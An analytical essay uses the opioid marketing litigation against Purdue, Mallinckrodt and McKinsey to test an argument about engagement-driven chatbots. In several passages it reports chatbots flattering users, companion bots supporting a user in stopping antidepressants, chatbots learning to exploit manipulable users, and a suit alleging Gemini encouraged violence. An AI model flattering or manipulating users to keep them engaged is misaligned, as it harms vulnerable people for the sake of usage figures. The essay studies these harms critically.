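# Lessons from opioid marketing litigation for the design of engagement-driven AI products

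## The argument from opioids to chatbots

Opioids, which include morphine, oxycodone, fentanyl and heroin, relieve pain and can cause addiction. American doctors prescribe some of them for cancer pain and after surgery or serious injury, and in the 1990s they began writing many more opioid prescriptions. Opioid overdoses killed 564,000 people in the United States between 1999 and 2020, and prescription opioids accounted for 263,000 of those deaths, according to *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices from 1997 to 2020* (2023). States, cities, counties and tribes sued the companies that made and sold the drugs, arguing that misleading promotion had contributed to the epidemic. The resulting settlements are worth more than $50 billion, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026). The litigation also made millions of internal company documents public.

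A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots, while Character.AI offers invented characters that people talk to for company. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Several lawyers and psychiatrists now compare chatbot companies with opioid makers. The opioid documents are relevant to that comparison because they show in unusual detail how a volume incentive works. A volume incentive is pay, targets or revenue that rise with how much of a product people use, regardless of how that use affects them.

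### OxyContin and its path to the patient

Purdue Pharma, a Connecticut company owned by the Sackler family, began selling OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone tablet, in 1996. This account follows *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021), which compares the tobacco and opioid cases. Oxycodone dates from 1916, but OxyContin was new in releasing it slowly, so that one tablet could hold up to 80 milligrams, against 10 in the strongest Percocet, an older rival, and could relieve pain for longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, let Purdue state that slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to abusers, although no trial had tested this. Users soon found that crushing the tablet released the whole dose at once. Many patients who took it as directed got eight hours of relief instead of the twelve Purdue had promised, so they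 needed more. Sales rose from $45 million in 1996 to $1.5 billion in 2002.

Manufacturers sell prescription drugs to distributors, which supply the pharmacies that dispense them to patients with a doctor's prescription. Insurers often pay much of the price. Because doctors choose the drug, opioid makers aimed their promotion chiefly at them, much of it through detailing, or visits by company sales representatives. Distributors and pharmacies have a legal duty to guard against diversion, the transfer of a prescribed drug to someone else for illicit use. Three distributors handle roughly 85% of the American drug supply, so a few companies could see a large share of shipments.

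### The litigation in outline

The California Attorney General's statement on the settlement that closed the Purdue case, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026), covers the later steps in the litigation.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | The first wrongful-death suit over OxyContin begins in Scioto County, Ohio | Engstrom and Rabin |
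| June 2001 | West Virginia's attorney general sues Purdue over its promotion of the drug | Engstrom and Rabin |
| May 2007 | Purdue pleads guilty to a felony, admits that it falsely advertised OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals, and agrees to pay more than $600 million | Engstrom and Rabin |
| July 2014 | States and local governments start a second, far larger wave of suits | Engstrom and Rabin |
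| December 2017 | A judicial panel gathers the federal cases before one judge in Ohio | Engstrom and Rabin |
| September 2019 | Purdue files for bankruptcy | California Attorney General |
| June 2024 | The Supreme Court strikes down parts of a first settlement with the Sacklers | California Attorney General |
| June 2025 | Fifty-five attorneys general sign a new settlement, worth $7.4 billion | California Attorney General |
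| April 2026 | A federal judge sentences Purdue under a plea deal of 2020 | Mulvihill |
| May 2026 | The settlement takes effect, and a new company, Knoa Pharma, takes over Purdue's manufacturing | California Attorney General |

In late October 2026, a bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's mansion, whose proceeds will go towards the settlement (Colliander, 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

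Patients who sued in the early years mostly lost. Haffajee (2017), in *Will Public Health Litigation Help to Solve the Opioid Crisis?*, describes two of the defences they faced. Companies argued that the FDA had approved the drugs, and that other people's choices, such as a doctor overprescribing or a patient ignoring the directions, had intervened between the company's conduct and the injury. Governments instead sued over harm to whole populations. Terry (2019), in *The Opioid Litigation Unicorn*, reduces their case to two allegations, that manufacturers oversold the drugs and that distributors failed to catch suspicious orders. Both allegations depend on what companies did and knew, so company files are important evidence. The UCSF-JHU Opioid Industry Documents Archive, a free public collection at two American universities, now holds emails, memos, sales reports, budgets and depositions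 from these cases. Under the 2026 settlement, Purdue and the Sacklers must release more than 30 million further documents.

### What makes a chatbot engagement-driven

An engagement metric measures how much or how often people use a product. The daily active user count is the number of different people who use it on a given day. The return rate is the share of users who come back after a set interval, such as the share of Monday's new users who open the product again a week later. Session length is the time, or the number of messages, between opening a conversation and leaving it.

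Nearly every software company measures engagement, but a product is engagement-driven only when the company designs, trains or selects it partly to raise an engagement metric. A designer might add a notification that prompts users to return. An engineer might train the model on a user-feedback reward, a signal computed from people's reactions, such as a thumbs up or a continued conversation. A manager might run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, and release the version that people return to more often.

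Much of the worry concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests. People may enjoy flattery and come back for it. But no engagement metric separates heavy use from harmful use, meaning use that leaves the user or others worse off than less use, or another product, would have. A student who spends four hours a day learning calculus from a chatbot may be much better off for it. A ten-minute conversation can be harmful if it persuades someone to stop taking a necessary medicine.

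### The six premises

The comparison, set out as an argument, runs as follows.

1. Volume incentives steered opioid promotion toward harmful use.
2. The promotion caused extra harm, beyond what would have happened without it.
3. The companies' own data showed the problem before outsiders could see it.
4. Some chatbot companies tune their products, or select them for release, on similar quantities.
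5. That tuning increases harmful use.
6. So AI companies should measure the matching internal evidence, let outsiders audit it, and disclose it.

Premises 1 to 3 are historical claims that documents and death statistics can settle. Purdue's 2007 guilty plea establishes that it misled doctors about addiction. Premise 2 needs separate evidence, because a false claim could have sold many pills without causing many deaths. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (2025) cites economic research as evidence that OxyContin's introduction and marketing played a leading part in the growth of overdose deaths. For premise 3, the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue and OxyContin* (2013) reports that Purdue started an internal program in 2002 to identify reckless prescribers, but that a company scientist did not present a study of suspected risky prescribers at a conference until eleven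 years later. This establishes that Purdue had relevant data and was looking at it. How much it saw, and when, has to be determined from the internal sales documents.

Premises 4 and 5 are separate empirical claims about AI, though people often conflate them. Psychiatric Times (2025), in a hostile commentary, called OpenAI's aim of "healthy engagement" a euphemism for a more flattering and more addictive model. If true, that would bear on premise 4, but it would not show how many users were harmed. In tests for the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), companion chatbots at first discouraged a user from abruptly stopping medication, but later in the conversations two characters supported the user in coming off antidepressants and supplied personalized schedules for doing so. This advice is plainly dangerous, but the tests could not establish that engagement tuning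 produced it. A study reported in Live Science's *'Meth is what makes you able to do your job'* is more relevant, since it found that chatbots learned to exploit the rare users who were vulnerable to manipulation. It is still unclear how far that finding applies to products on sale.

Premise 6 is a recommendation, and it could hold even if premise 5 is weak. Suppose nobody knows whether tuning for return rate harms users. A company that runs A/B tests already has two randomly chosen groups, so it could compare how the users in each group fare as well as how often they return. Measuring harm would take extra work, but the result would help to settle premise 5. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to measure, but a weaker reason to compel publication, which can compromise privacy and reveal trade secrets in ways that private measurement does not. If good experiments found that the tuning did *not*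 increase harmful use, most of the case for compulsory disclosure would disappear. Premise 6 also depends on premise 3, because if opioid companies' files had held nothing that outsiders could not already see, there would be little to learn from opening other companies' files.

### Where the likeness fails

A patient can become addicted to opioids at the recommended dose, and stopping brings on physical withdrawal. Chatbots don't act on the body this way, which threatens premise 5 because they lack part of the mechanism by which opioid promotion led to deaths. In Psychiatric Times' *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, the lawyer Dov Grunschlag relays the reply of social media plaintiffs that platforms are worse than tobacco and opioids because they are addictive by design rather than by nature. This argument has some moral force, but as evidence it assumes what premises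 4 and 5 have to prove, that companies designed their products to be compulsive and that the compulsion does harm.

A second difference is that a doctor stood between Purdue and the patient, whereas a chatbot reaches its user directly. Purdue rewarded its salespeople for persuading doctors, who were supposed to protect their patients. Courts treated the doctor as a "learned intermediary", so a maker that had adequately warned the doctor had generally met its duty. This difference weakens the likeness in premise 4, because a sales bonus for persuading doctors only distantly resembles a training signal taken from users. Users may well be worse off without a licensed professional between them and the product.

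Death certificates also record overdose deaths, though imperfectly (Engstrom and Rabin cite an estimate that official figures miss 20% to 35% of the toll), so economists can test whether deaths rose faster where promotion was heavier. Death certificates don't record a chatbot's involvement, and no national register records harms such as a ruined marriage or a delusion that lasted three months. This makes premise 5 much harder to test from outside the companies, whether or not it is true. That strengthens the case for internal measurement in premise 6, but companies would have to develop their own measures of harm, while opioid researchers could use existing death records.

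Illegal resale is another difference between opioids and chatbots. Some of the people whom OxyContin killed never had a prescription for it, and some who began on pills moved to heroin or illicit fentanyl. The harm in premise 2 therefore includes harm from a black market, and chatbot conversations have no such market, so the size of the opioid effect can't be used to estimate the size of any effect in premise 5. Resale also complicated the remedy. Engstrom and Rabin report evidence that heroin deaths rose after Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush in 2010, and they warn that restricting legal pills can raise deaths in the short term. A person cut off from one chatbot may likewise find another with fewer safeguards, though the alternative would normally be legal and could be covered by the same rules.

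Finally, a chatbot's output is text that differs for each user. Social media companies already invoke the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. Similar arguments, whatever their merits for text that a company's own model writes, could limit the disclosure rules in premise 6. Tailoring also makes chatbots harder to test. Every 80-milligram tablet is alike, so a laboratory can test one and know what the rest contain. The companion chatbots in the Consumer Federation of America's test gave sound advice early in a conversation and bad advice later, so an auditor who asked only one question would have passed them. However, a company that keeps its chat logs can see far more about how people use its product than Purdue ever could.

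### Why opioids, and who has compared them

Tobacco is the more familiar comparison, and *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) used it when Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. But chatbots are more like opioids in one respect, because the problem is to reduce harmful use while keeping the rest. Smoking has little social use, so governments can tax it heavily and ban it in public places without much regret. Opioids relieve severe pain, and a crude cut in supply hurts patients who need them.

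Opioids also had a regulator's approval and reached people through advisers they trusted. Cigarette advertising went straight to smokers, and a social media feed mostly shows other users' posts, with no professional vouching for them. A chatbot is both the product and the adviser, so a person who relies on it may be in something like a patient's position. But chatbots generally don't go through an equivalent of the FDA's assessment of a drug's benefits and risks before release, so AI companies mostly can't use the opioid makers' defence that a regulator had cleared the product.

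Hayden Miller, a partner at the law firm Brown Rudnick, compared chatbots to opioids in *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (Bloomberg Law, 9 April 2026). He starts from *Gavalas v. Google*, in which the plaintiff alleges that Gemini encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide. Miller argues that suits over a single death, like this one, may be an early warning of mass litigation. In 2012 opioids looked like an accepted part of medicine, and blame fell on careless doctors. In 2017 a panel consolidated 64 opioid cases, and more than 3,000 followed. Many of the plaintiffs alleged public nuisance, meaning unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as public health. This avoided some of the problems of proof in product liability. Regulators also became stricter. The Drug Enforcement Administration approved a record oxycodone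 quota in 2013 but cut quotas sharply a few years later. Purdue, Mallinckrodt, Endo, Rite Aid and Insys all went bankrupt. Miller argues that opioids were no exception, citing the social media cases, which numbered 2,634 in one federal proceeding by April 2026.

He writes about legal exposure and does not discuss engagement metrics or how companies tune their models, so his article does not support premises 4 and 5. His forecast also rests on two litigations that grew, and early suits do not always grow. Haffajee (2020), in *The Public Health Value of Opioid Litigation*, describes the lead paint litigation, which mostly did not. Governments began suing lead paint makers for public nuisance in 1999, but most failed to prove causation, and one California case took 17 years to win.

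Others have made the comparison more briefly. When a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, National Law Review described an "AI playbook" following the opioid and tobacco ones. Allen Frances, a psychiatrist who wrote the Psychiatric Times article with Grunschlag, cites the Purdue settlement to argue that lawsuits will restrain AI companies where regulators have not. Grunschlag is more careful, and grants that using social media and using AI are not the same. Most relevant to premise 3, Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will focus on failure to warn and on concealed data about risk. To prove concealment, they would need internal metrics, test results or staff warnings showing that the company's product encouraged harmful use, and they would need to establish who had read them.

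## How sales pay, targets and prescriber data steered opioid promotion

Opioid makers held detailed internal metrics from the start because they needed them to sell pills. When a pharmacy fills a prescription, it records the drug, the dose and the prescriber. IMS Health, a data company that Arthur Sackler helped to found, bought these records from most American pharmacies and sold drug makers regularly updated data on what each doctor prescribed. *Diverting Data and Drugs* (Lentacker, Pham and Chernesky, 2024) traces how this data was used through 1.4 million internal records from Mallinckrodt, which is less famous than Purdue but sold about eleven times as many opioid doses between 2006 and 2014. Internal records like these are the main evidence for premise 1, that volume incentives steered promotion toward harmful use, and for premise 3, that the companies' own data showed the problem before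 outsiders could see it.

### Visiting the doctors who prescribed most

*Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, describes how Purdue used the data. Each sales representative had a territory and a list of about 105 to 140 doctors to visit. Daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports listed the doctors who had prescribed OxyContin or other opioids, with the number of prescriptions, and Purdue told its representatives to focus on the high prescribers. A representative made about 35 visits a week and typically saw each doctor every three or four weeks. Purdue more than doubled its own sales force between 1996 and 2000, and the combined list grew from roughly 33,400–44,500 doctors to 70,500–94,000.

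Targeting high prescribers was sensible sales practice. A visit costs about the same whether the doctor treats two patients in severe pain or two hundred, and the high prescribers included cancer and pain specialists with good reason to use opioids. The targeting was also lawful. Several states tried to stop drug companies from buying data on named doctors, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that a state could not forbid commercial use of the data while allowing its use in research.

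A count of prescriptions does not distinguish a busy cancer clinic from a doctor who sells prescriptions for cash. This matters more when a few doctors write most of the prescriptions. In *United States of America v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*, the U.S. Department of Justice document setting out the 2020 criminal charges, prosecutors alleged that Purdue knew the top 2% of opioid prescribers wrote close to 80% of OxyContin prescriptions. Purdue marked these doctors "Super Core" and "Core" on its call lists. Prosecutors also alleged that it kept compiling the lists after its own analysis showed that the highest prescribers were the most likely to be involved in diversion.

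### What the bonuses rewarded

GAO found that the average Purdue sales representative earned a $55,000 salary and a $71,500 bonus in 2001. Bonuses that year ranged from nearly $15,000 to nearly $240,000, a range that *Harmful Marketing* cites from Art Van Zee's 2009 article on OxyContin's promotion. Purdue estimated that bonuses tied to OxyContin grew from about $1 million in 1996 to about $40 million in 2001. Bonuses depended on meeting sales quotas for all the company's products, and one part of the formula tracked growth. The quota rose with OxyContin sales, so a representative had to sell more of the drug each year to earn the same bonus.

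A single doctor could make a large difference to a sales territory's total. In 2001 the US Attorney for the Western District of Virginia told Purdue that a bonus might depend on one doctor's prescribing, and the company then limited what a representative could earn from growth in any one doctor's prescriptions. Unlike warnings and staff training, this limit changed the incentive itself.

Mallinckrodt tied pay more directly to prescriptions. The company paid about $5 million a year for IMS prescription data and used it to set targets for some 250 territories. Once representatives met their target, each additional prescription could earn them up to $100. In December 2011, one representative wrote that she had reached 466 of the 521 prescriptions she was targeting for Exalgo, a brand of the opioid hydromorphone, and that falling short made her "sick to [her] stomach".

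Such a scheme gives representatives a reason to focus on doctors who already prescribe heavily. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a visit raises a doctor's prescribing by 5%. A doctor who writes 20 prescriptions a month will write one more, worth up to $100 to a representative who has already met the target, while a doctor who writes 600 will write 30 more, worth up to $3,000. The representative can earn that money without knowing why the second doctor prescribes so much.

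### From cancer to chronic pain, and toward stronger tablets

Purdue's older opioid, MS Contin, was mainly a cancer drug in its early years. Generic competition and the coming expiry of MS Contin's patents gave Purdue a reason to develop OxyContin, according to *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*. Cancer pain is a limited market, and from the launch Purdue also promoted OxyContin for pain from arthritis, injuries and chronic disease. It urged doctors to use OxyContin as the drug "to start with and to stay with".

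GAO reports that during the promotional campaign, OxyContin prescriptions for cancer pain rose from about 250,000 in 1997 to just over 1 million in 2002, while those for other pain rose from about 670,000 to 6.2 million. Pain other than cancer accounted for roughly seven-eighths of the growth. By 2003 nearly half of OxyContin's prescribers were primary care doctors, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) worried that many had too little training in treating pain.

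There was a respectable medical case for the shift toward prescribing opioids for non-cancer pain. The World Health Organization had said since 1986 that doctors undertreated pain, the FDA had approved OxyContin for moderate to severe pain of any kind lasting more than a few days, and in 1995 the American Pain Society urged doctors to check pain as routinely as pulse or temperature. The shift also extended beyond Purdue. The share of prescriptions written for non-cancer pain rose from 46% to 72% for Duragesic, a rival fentanyl patch, and from 42% to 65% for morphine products. Some of OxyContin's growth would probably have come without the promotion. But patients with chronic back pain may take an opioid for decades, so they have much longer to develop an addiction than most patients with terminal cancer.

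Doses also tend to rise with long use, because the body grows tolerant to opioids and needs more for the same relief, so a doctor who raises a patient's dose may be practising good medicine. Purdue's Canadian advertising encouraged higher doses more openly. *Facts supporting call for a criminal investigation of Purdue Pharma in Canada* records that an OxyContin advertisement in *Canadian Family Physician* in 2000 promised "no ceiling to analgesic efficacy". Purdue first sold tablets of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, and later added 80 and 160 milligrams for patients already taking opioids. It withdrew the 160 milligram tablet in 2001 to reduce the risk of overdose.

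The last column of this table divides OxyContin's sales by its prescriptions, using GAO's figures.

| Year | Purdue's own sales positions | Prescriptions | Sales per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 318 | 316,786 | $141 |
| 1997 | 319 | 924,375 | $136 |
| 1998 | 377 | 1,910,944 | $150 |
| 1999 | 471 | 3,504,827 | $158 |
| 2000 | 671 | 5,932,981 | $165 |
| 2001 | 766 | 7,183,327 | $189 |
| 2002 | 767 | 7,234,204 | $212 |

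Sales per prescription rose by half in six years. Stronger tablets could explain this increase, but so could higher prices or more tablets in each bottle, and the sales figures include some hospital sales that the prescription counts leave out. The evidence that pay pushed doses up is weaker than the evidence that it pushed representatives toward high prescribers. If Purdue set its quotas in dollars, a stronger, more expensive tablet would have contributed more toward them. Mallinckrodt paid commission on the number of prescriptions, so its representatives had no direct reason to prefer a higher dose.

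### The claim that addiction was rare

Doctors had long hesitated to prescribe opioids for chronic pain because they feared addiction. Starting in 1998, Purdue distributed 15,000 copies of a video in which a physician reassured doctors that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients. A second video, meant for patients in waiting rooms, repeated the figure. The FDA told GAO that nobody had substantiated the figure. Purdue did not send the first video to the FDA when it began using it, though the rules required it to, and the FDA did not review a later version until October 2002, after GAO had asked about it.

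Figures like this usually go back to a letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They reviewed the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one opioid and found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. The letter was unobjectionable as an observation about hospital patients, but Porter and Jick did not follow people who took opioids at home for months or years, so it could not support a claim about chronic pain. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* treats the misuse of the letter as well documented, but adds that the letter was only one of several publications intended to sway professional opinion. The FDA's label made matters worse by describing addiction, until 2001, as rare when doctors used opioids legitimately to manage pain. According to the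 revised label, no data existed to establish the true rate.

David Weissman and David Haddox coined the term "pseudoaddiction" in 1989 after treating a 17-year-old with leukaemia. They argued that the patient's demands for medicine looked like addiction but came from badly treated pain. Such patients exist, and a doctor who mistakes them for addicts will leave them in pain. Haddox later worked for Purdue, and several states alleged in their lawsuits that opioid makers taught doctors to respond to signs of addiction by considering a higher dose. The allegation matters because one case report cannot show how often such behaviour is pseudoaddiction rather than addiction.

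### How the steps worked together

The harm came from the way these steps combined, though each has an innocent explanation that many of the people who carried it out probably believed. Suppose a family doctor begins prescribing OxyContin for back pain. Some patients become tolerant or addicted and ask for more. The doctor has heard that addiction is rare and that a demanding patient may simply be in pain, so he prescribes more. The increase appears in the IMS data and moves him up the call list, and a representative whose quota has just risen visits him more often.

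No one in this sequence has to choose to cause harm. Addicted patients fill their prescriptions reliably, and a doctor who asks few questions attracts more of them, so harmful use raised the number that set representatives' pay, while careful doctors who tapered their patients off the drug lowered it. Premise 1 is true in this sense. The bonus did not depend on whether use was harmful, but in this market some of the most harmful use was also some of the heaviest. The same bonus would do much less damage in a market where heavy use is mostly good for people.

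Incentives explain whom Mallinckrodt courted better than they explain what any one doctor then did. In 2010 its north-eastern sales team made Eugene Gosy, a pain specialist in upstate New York who served as many as 10,000 patients, a "top target" for Exalgo. The team pursued him because of his volume and knew that he was under some scrutiny. Nine people looked after the account, and the representative noted that he rode a Harley and loved Rihanna. But Gosy turned out to be "actually quite conservative" about the new drug. The team failed to sell him much, and the company scaled back its efforts after he missed a dinner. Lentacker and colleagues report that prosecutors indicted him in 2016 and that he received a 70-month sentence after a plea deal.

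### McKinsey and the value of a visit

In 2013 the consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" OxyContin sales, according to HHS OIG's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* (2024). According to McKinsey's civil settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the firm told Purdue between about January 2013 and April 2014 to intensify its marketing to certain prescribers, some of whom were already prescribing very large quantities. By then, Purdue had continued to target high prescribers after its first guilty plea, in 2007, and after a change in the drug's label.

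In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a criminal charge as long as the company keeps to the terms. It admitted the facts in the first 209 paragraphs of an agreed statement about its work. It did not concede the government's claim that its advice caused doctors to write medically unnecessary prescriptions that Medicare and other public programs then paid for. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* says McKinsey "allegedly" did this.

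The advice made commercial sense only if visits changed what doctors prescribed. The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document cites Purdue's own marketing analyses, which showed that doctors wrote more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs when representatives visited them or gave them savings cards, which cut the price to the patient, and fewer when the visits stopped. Purdue was therefore measuring the effect of its promotion doctor by doctor. The comparison is less clean than an experiment, since Purdue stopped visiting some doctors because it suspected them, and those doctors might have cut back anyway.

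### Purdue's suspicious prescribers

Purdue could have used the same data to look for doctors who prescribed too much. GAO found that Purdue did not do so until the autumn of 2002, when it gave its sales representatives 11 warning signs to report, such as a sudden unexplained change in a doctor's prescribing or a large number of patients paying cash. By September 2003 Purdue had referred 39 doctors and other professionals to the authorities. Most of those referrals began with reports from sales representatives, even though making them went against the representatives' own financial interest. In 2001 Purdue had also tried to predict which counties would develop an abuse problem, but it gave up the next year after concluding that nearly two-thirds of the counties it had picked had none.

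The 2002 program later became the subject of Purdue's second guilty plea. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020) lists the facts the company agreed to. Senior employees reviewed each report about a doctor and decided whether representatives should "continue calling" or "cease calling", and Purdue referred to the doctors it should avoid as Region Zero. From about May 2007, the month of its first plea, until about March 2017, Purdue failed to properly report more than 100 prescribers to the DEA and kept visiting them, although it had enough information to report them and stop. The DEA sets a yearly limit on opioid production based on medical need. Purdue gave the agency sales figures to help set that limit and presented them as medically related, without disclosing that Region Zero doctors had written more than 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions.

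Purdue also admitted conspiring to help doctors dispense its drugs without a legitimate medical purpose. It admitted paying two doctors speaking fees and other sums, partly to induce them to prescribe more, and paying the medical records company Practice Fusion for software alerts intended to raise sales.

The U.S. Department of Justice alleged more than Purdue admitted. Prosecutors alleged that reports or data analysis had drawn Purdue's attention to about 6,500 prescribers and pharmacies between 2007 and 2018, and that in thousands of cases the company stopped visiting a doctor but did not alert any authority. Region Zero doctors brought in over $100 million a year, and executives sometimes gave the board figures for each doctor. When Purdue introduced a tablet that was harder to crush in 2010, Region Zero prescriptions fell by two-thirds. If that figure is right, it suggests that abusers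 had accounted for most of these doctors' demand, because the change should have mattered little to patients who swallowed their tablets whole.

The charging document describes individual doctors without naming them. In October 2009, a Purdue representative reported a pharmacist's complaint that a Nevada doctor's patients were selling their prescriptions. Purdue received a second report in 2010 that local pharmacists called the doctor "Candyman". It placed the doctor in Region Zero that August but removed them in October 2011, although it knew that a nurse at the practice had been writing opioid prescriptions without authority. A draft memo cited the "substantial decline" in the doctor's opioid prescribing as a reason to resume sales visits. From October 2009 to 2018, Purdue's representatives visited the doctor about 371 times, and the doctor's OxyContin prescriptions brought in more than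 $4.9 million.

In another case, from New York in 2014, the representative asked to stop visiting a doctor, and a senior employee recommended referring the doctor to the DEA. A colleague objected that "we only really have information told to us from others", and within hours the group decided to keep calling on the doctor. The objection was a fair reason for caution about a referral, since a false report can ruin a career, but Purdue could have stopped promoting opioids to the doctor without accusing anyone. A court convicted the doctor of unlawful distribution in 2018.

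In these cases, sales representatives wrote the damaging reports, and salaried senior staff in the anti-diversion program overruled them. The incentive to increase sales volume came more from the company's revenue than from anyone's commission, so reforming the representatives' bonuses might not have changed the decisions.

### Mallinckrodt's view of Florida

Mallinckrodt's brand-name business resembled Purdue's. Fathalla Mashali, a doctor in the Boston area, prescribed Exalgo only occasionally, and a sales director complained that he was "not doing it right". After some coaching, a sales representative turned him into the area's largest Exalgo prescriber, and a September 2013 review praised the result. That month, news came that Mashali had lost his licence and been charged with inventing patient records to divert opioids. The sales director tried to work out how losing him would affect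 the Worcester market. Mashali went to prison for eight years.

Mallinckrodt's far larger generic business gave it a different kind of data. The company sold generic pills to distributors and promised them a rebate, called a chargeback, once they had resold the pills. To claim it, a distributor had to report the date and size of each shipment and the address of the pharmacy or clinic that received it, so Mallinckrodt could track where its pills went. Lentacker and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2012, nearly half of its oxycodone tablets went through pharmacies or doctors' offices in Florida, where buyers from other states queued at "pain clinics" to get prescriptions without a medical examination.

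Federal rules required manufacturers to look for and report suspicious orders. Karen Harper, who ran this work at Mallinckrodt, was using chargeback reports to trace bottles to South Florida by 2009. She also tried to estimate the "potential lost business" from stricter controls. When her system flagged an order, the company labelled it "peculiar" because calling it "suspicious" would have required it to tell the DEA. An account manager then asked the distributor to explain the order, and the distributor always had an explanation, such as that sales had gone up in August and September.

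The Mallinckrodt account managers who collected these explanations earned bonuses on their distributors' sales, in some cases more than $100,000 a year, but nothing for stopping diversion. The DEA had advised against giving salespeople this role, and the company knew of the advice by 2008. According to New Hampshire's attorney general, the company's system flagged 37,817 of about 53 million orders between 2003 and 2011, and the company stopped and reported 33 of them. It reported no orders from August 2008 to October 2010, at the height of the Florida trade.

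Commercial staff found other uses for the data. In September 2010 KeySource, a distributor in Ohio, asked its account manager at Mallinckrodt about a Florida pharmacy that was ordering large amounts of oxycodone. The records showed that the pharmacy was also buying from four other distributors. Splitting purchases this way is a classic sign of diversion because it keeps each order small enough to escape notice. The manager passed this on as useful market information and added "Shhhhhhhhhhhhh".

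### Having the data, understanding it and intending the harm

Accounts of these cases often conflate having data, understanding it and intending harm. A company has data on a fact if someone could work that fact out from its records. It understands the data once a person with some authority has done so. It intends the harm only if people there want the harm, or want something they know includes it.

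From 1996 to 2002 Purdue had data on individual prescribers but did not search it for abuse. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* notes that when OxyContin went on sale, it was already known that crushing a tablet could release 68% of its oxycodone. Purdue's market research from 1996 onwards found that the drug's "biggest negative" was its abuse potential, according to the court filing quoted in BioSpace's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty*. Market research usually records what customers think, so this finding is good evidence that Purdue knew abuse worried doctors, but weaker evidence that it knew how much abuse was happening.

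After 2002, however, Purdue understood its data on the doctors in Region Zero, because senior employees had read a report and made a decision about each one. Mallinckrodt is harder to classify. Harper's office understood that the company's pills were reaching illegal clinics, while the account managers had strong reasons not to look closely. McKinsey's case also depends on what the firm understood. The government contends that it was "aware of the ongoing opioid crisis" when it gave its advice. McKinsey (2024) wrote that it "should have appreciated the harm", which is an apology for failing to understand, although the firm also accepted the facts and allegations behind the charges.

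In its 2007 plea, Purdue admitted that "certain" supervisors and employees had made false claims about addiction "with the intent to defraud or mislead" between December 1995 and June 2001. Legal papers reproduced in *Purdue settlement* (2026) state that the company had no clinical studies to support the claims. Purdue therefore admitted intent to deceive, which is serious but is not the same as intent to harm, since a person can lie about a risk while hoping that nobody gets hurt. The three executives who pleaded guilty alongside the company did so as responsible officers, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia noted that prosecutors had not charged them with personal knowledge or intent. The 2020 plea comes closer to intended harm because Purdue admitted that it knowingly conspired to help doctors dispense opioids without a medical purpose, although its aim was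 still to sell the drug. The Sacklers' separate deal that year involved no admission of wrongdoing, according to Good Morning America's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma expected to plead guilty to charges*.

Premise 3 requires only data and some understanding, and the evidence supports a narrower version of it than the one usually stated. Outsiders noticed the harm early: treatment centres and emergency rooms in one area were seeing patients addicted to OxyContin by 1999, and newspapers were covering the problem in 2000, two years before Purdue searched its own records. Many of the reports in the Region Zero files began with a pharmacist who had already noticed the problem. But outsiders had no way to combine what they saw. The main federal survey of drug-related emergency visits produced results about a year late, could not make estimates for rural areas and usually did not identify the brand.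 Purdue had prescription counts for named doctors across the country within days or weeks, and Mallinckrodt could see a pharmacy's orders from five distributors when each distributor could see only its own. The DEA also held transaction records, but it did not have the staff to review them all and relied on the companies to flag bad orders.

### How far to trust the documents

Sceptics can fairly object that plaintiffs' lawyers picked these documents out of millions, and that most of the cases settled before a court could test them. Any search of 1.4 million records will find some ugly emails, and even Lentacker and colleagues call the "Shhhh" message "perhaps unusual in its bluntness". Nobody has drawn a random sample of the files to see how often staff turned business away. Purdue may also look worse than its rivals because it gave GAO's auditors more detail than three other opioid makers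 did, which cited commercial secrecy.

The objection that lawyers selected the evidence applies to some of it more than the rest. GAO obtained its figures on pay, call lists and prescriptions through its own audit, finished in 2003, and Purdue's representatives described its report as generally "fair and balanced". Selection is also less of a concern for totals than for emails, because a lawyer can pick out a shocking email more easily than a total such as the 33 orders a company reported out of 37,817. However, that total comes from a state's law office, and the company settled without the figure being tested.

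Purdue's admissions are stronger evidence than allegations, but its lawyers negotiated the text. Purdue probably admitted as little as it could because it faced other suits, though it was bankrupt, had a strong interest in ending the case, and might have conceded a doubtful point to do so. This is one reason to treat the 100 prescribers and the 1.4 million prescriptions as established, and the 6,500 reports and the $100 million a year as allegations.

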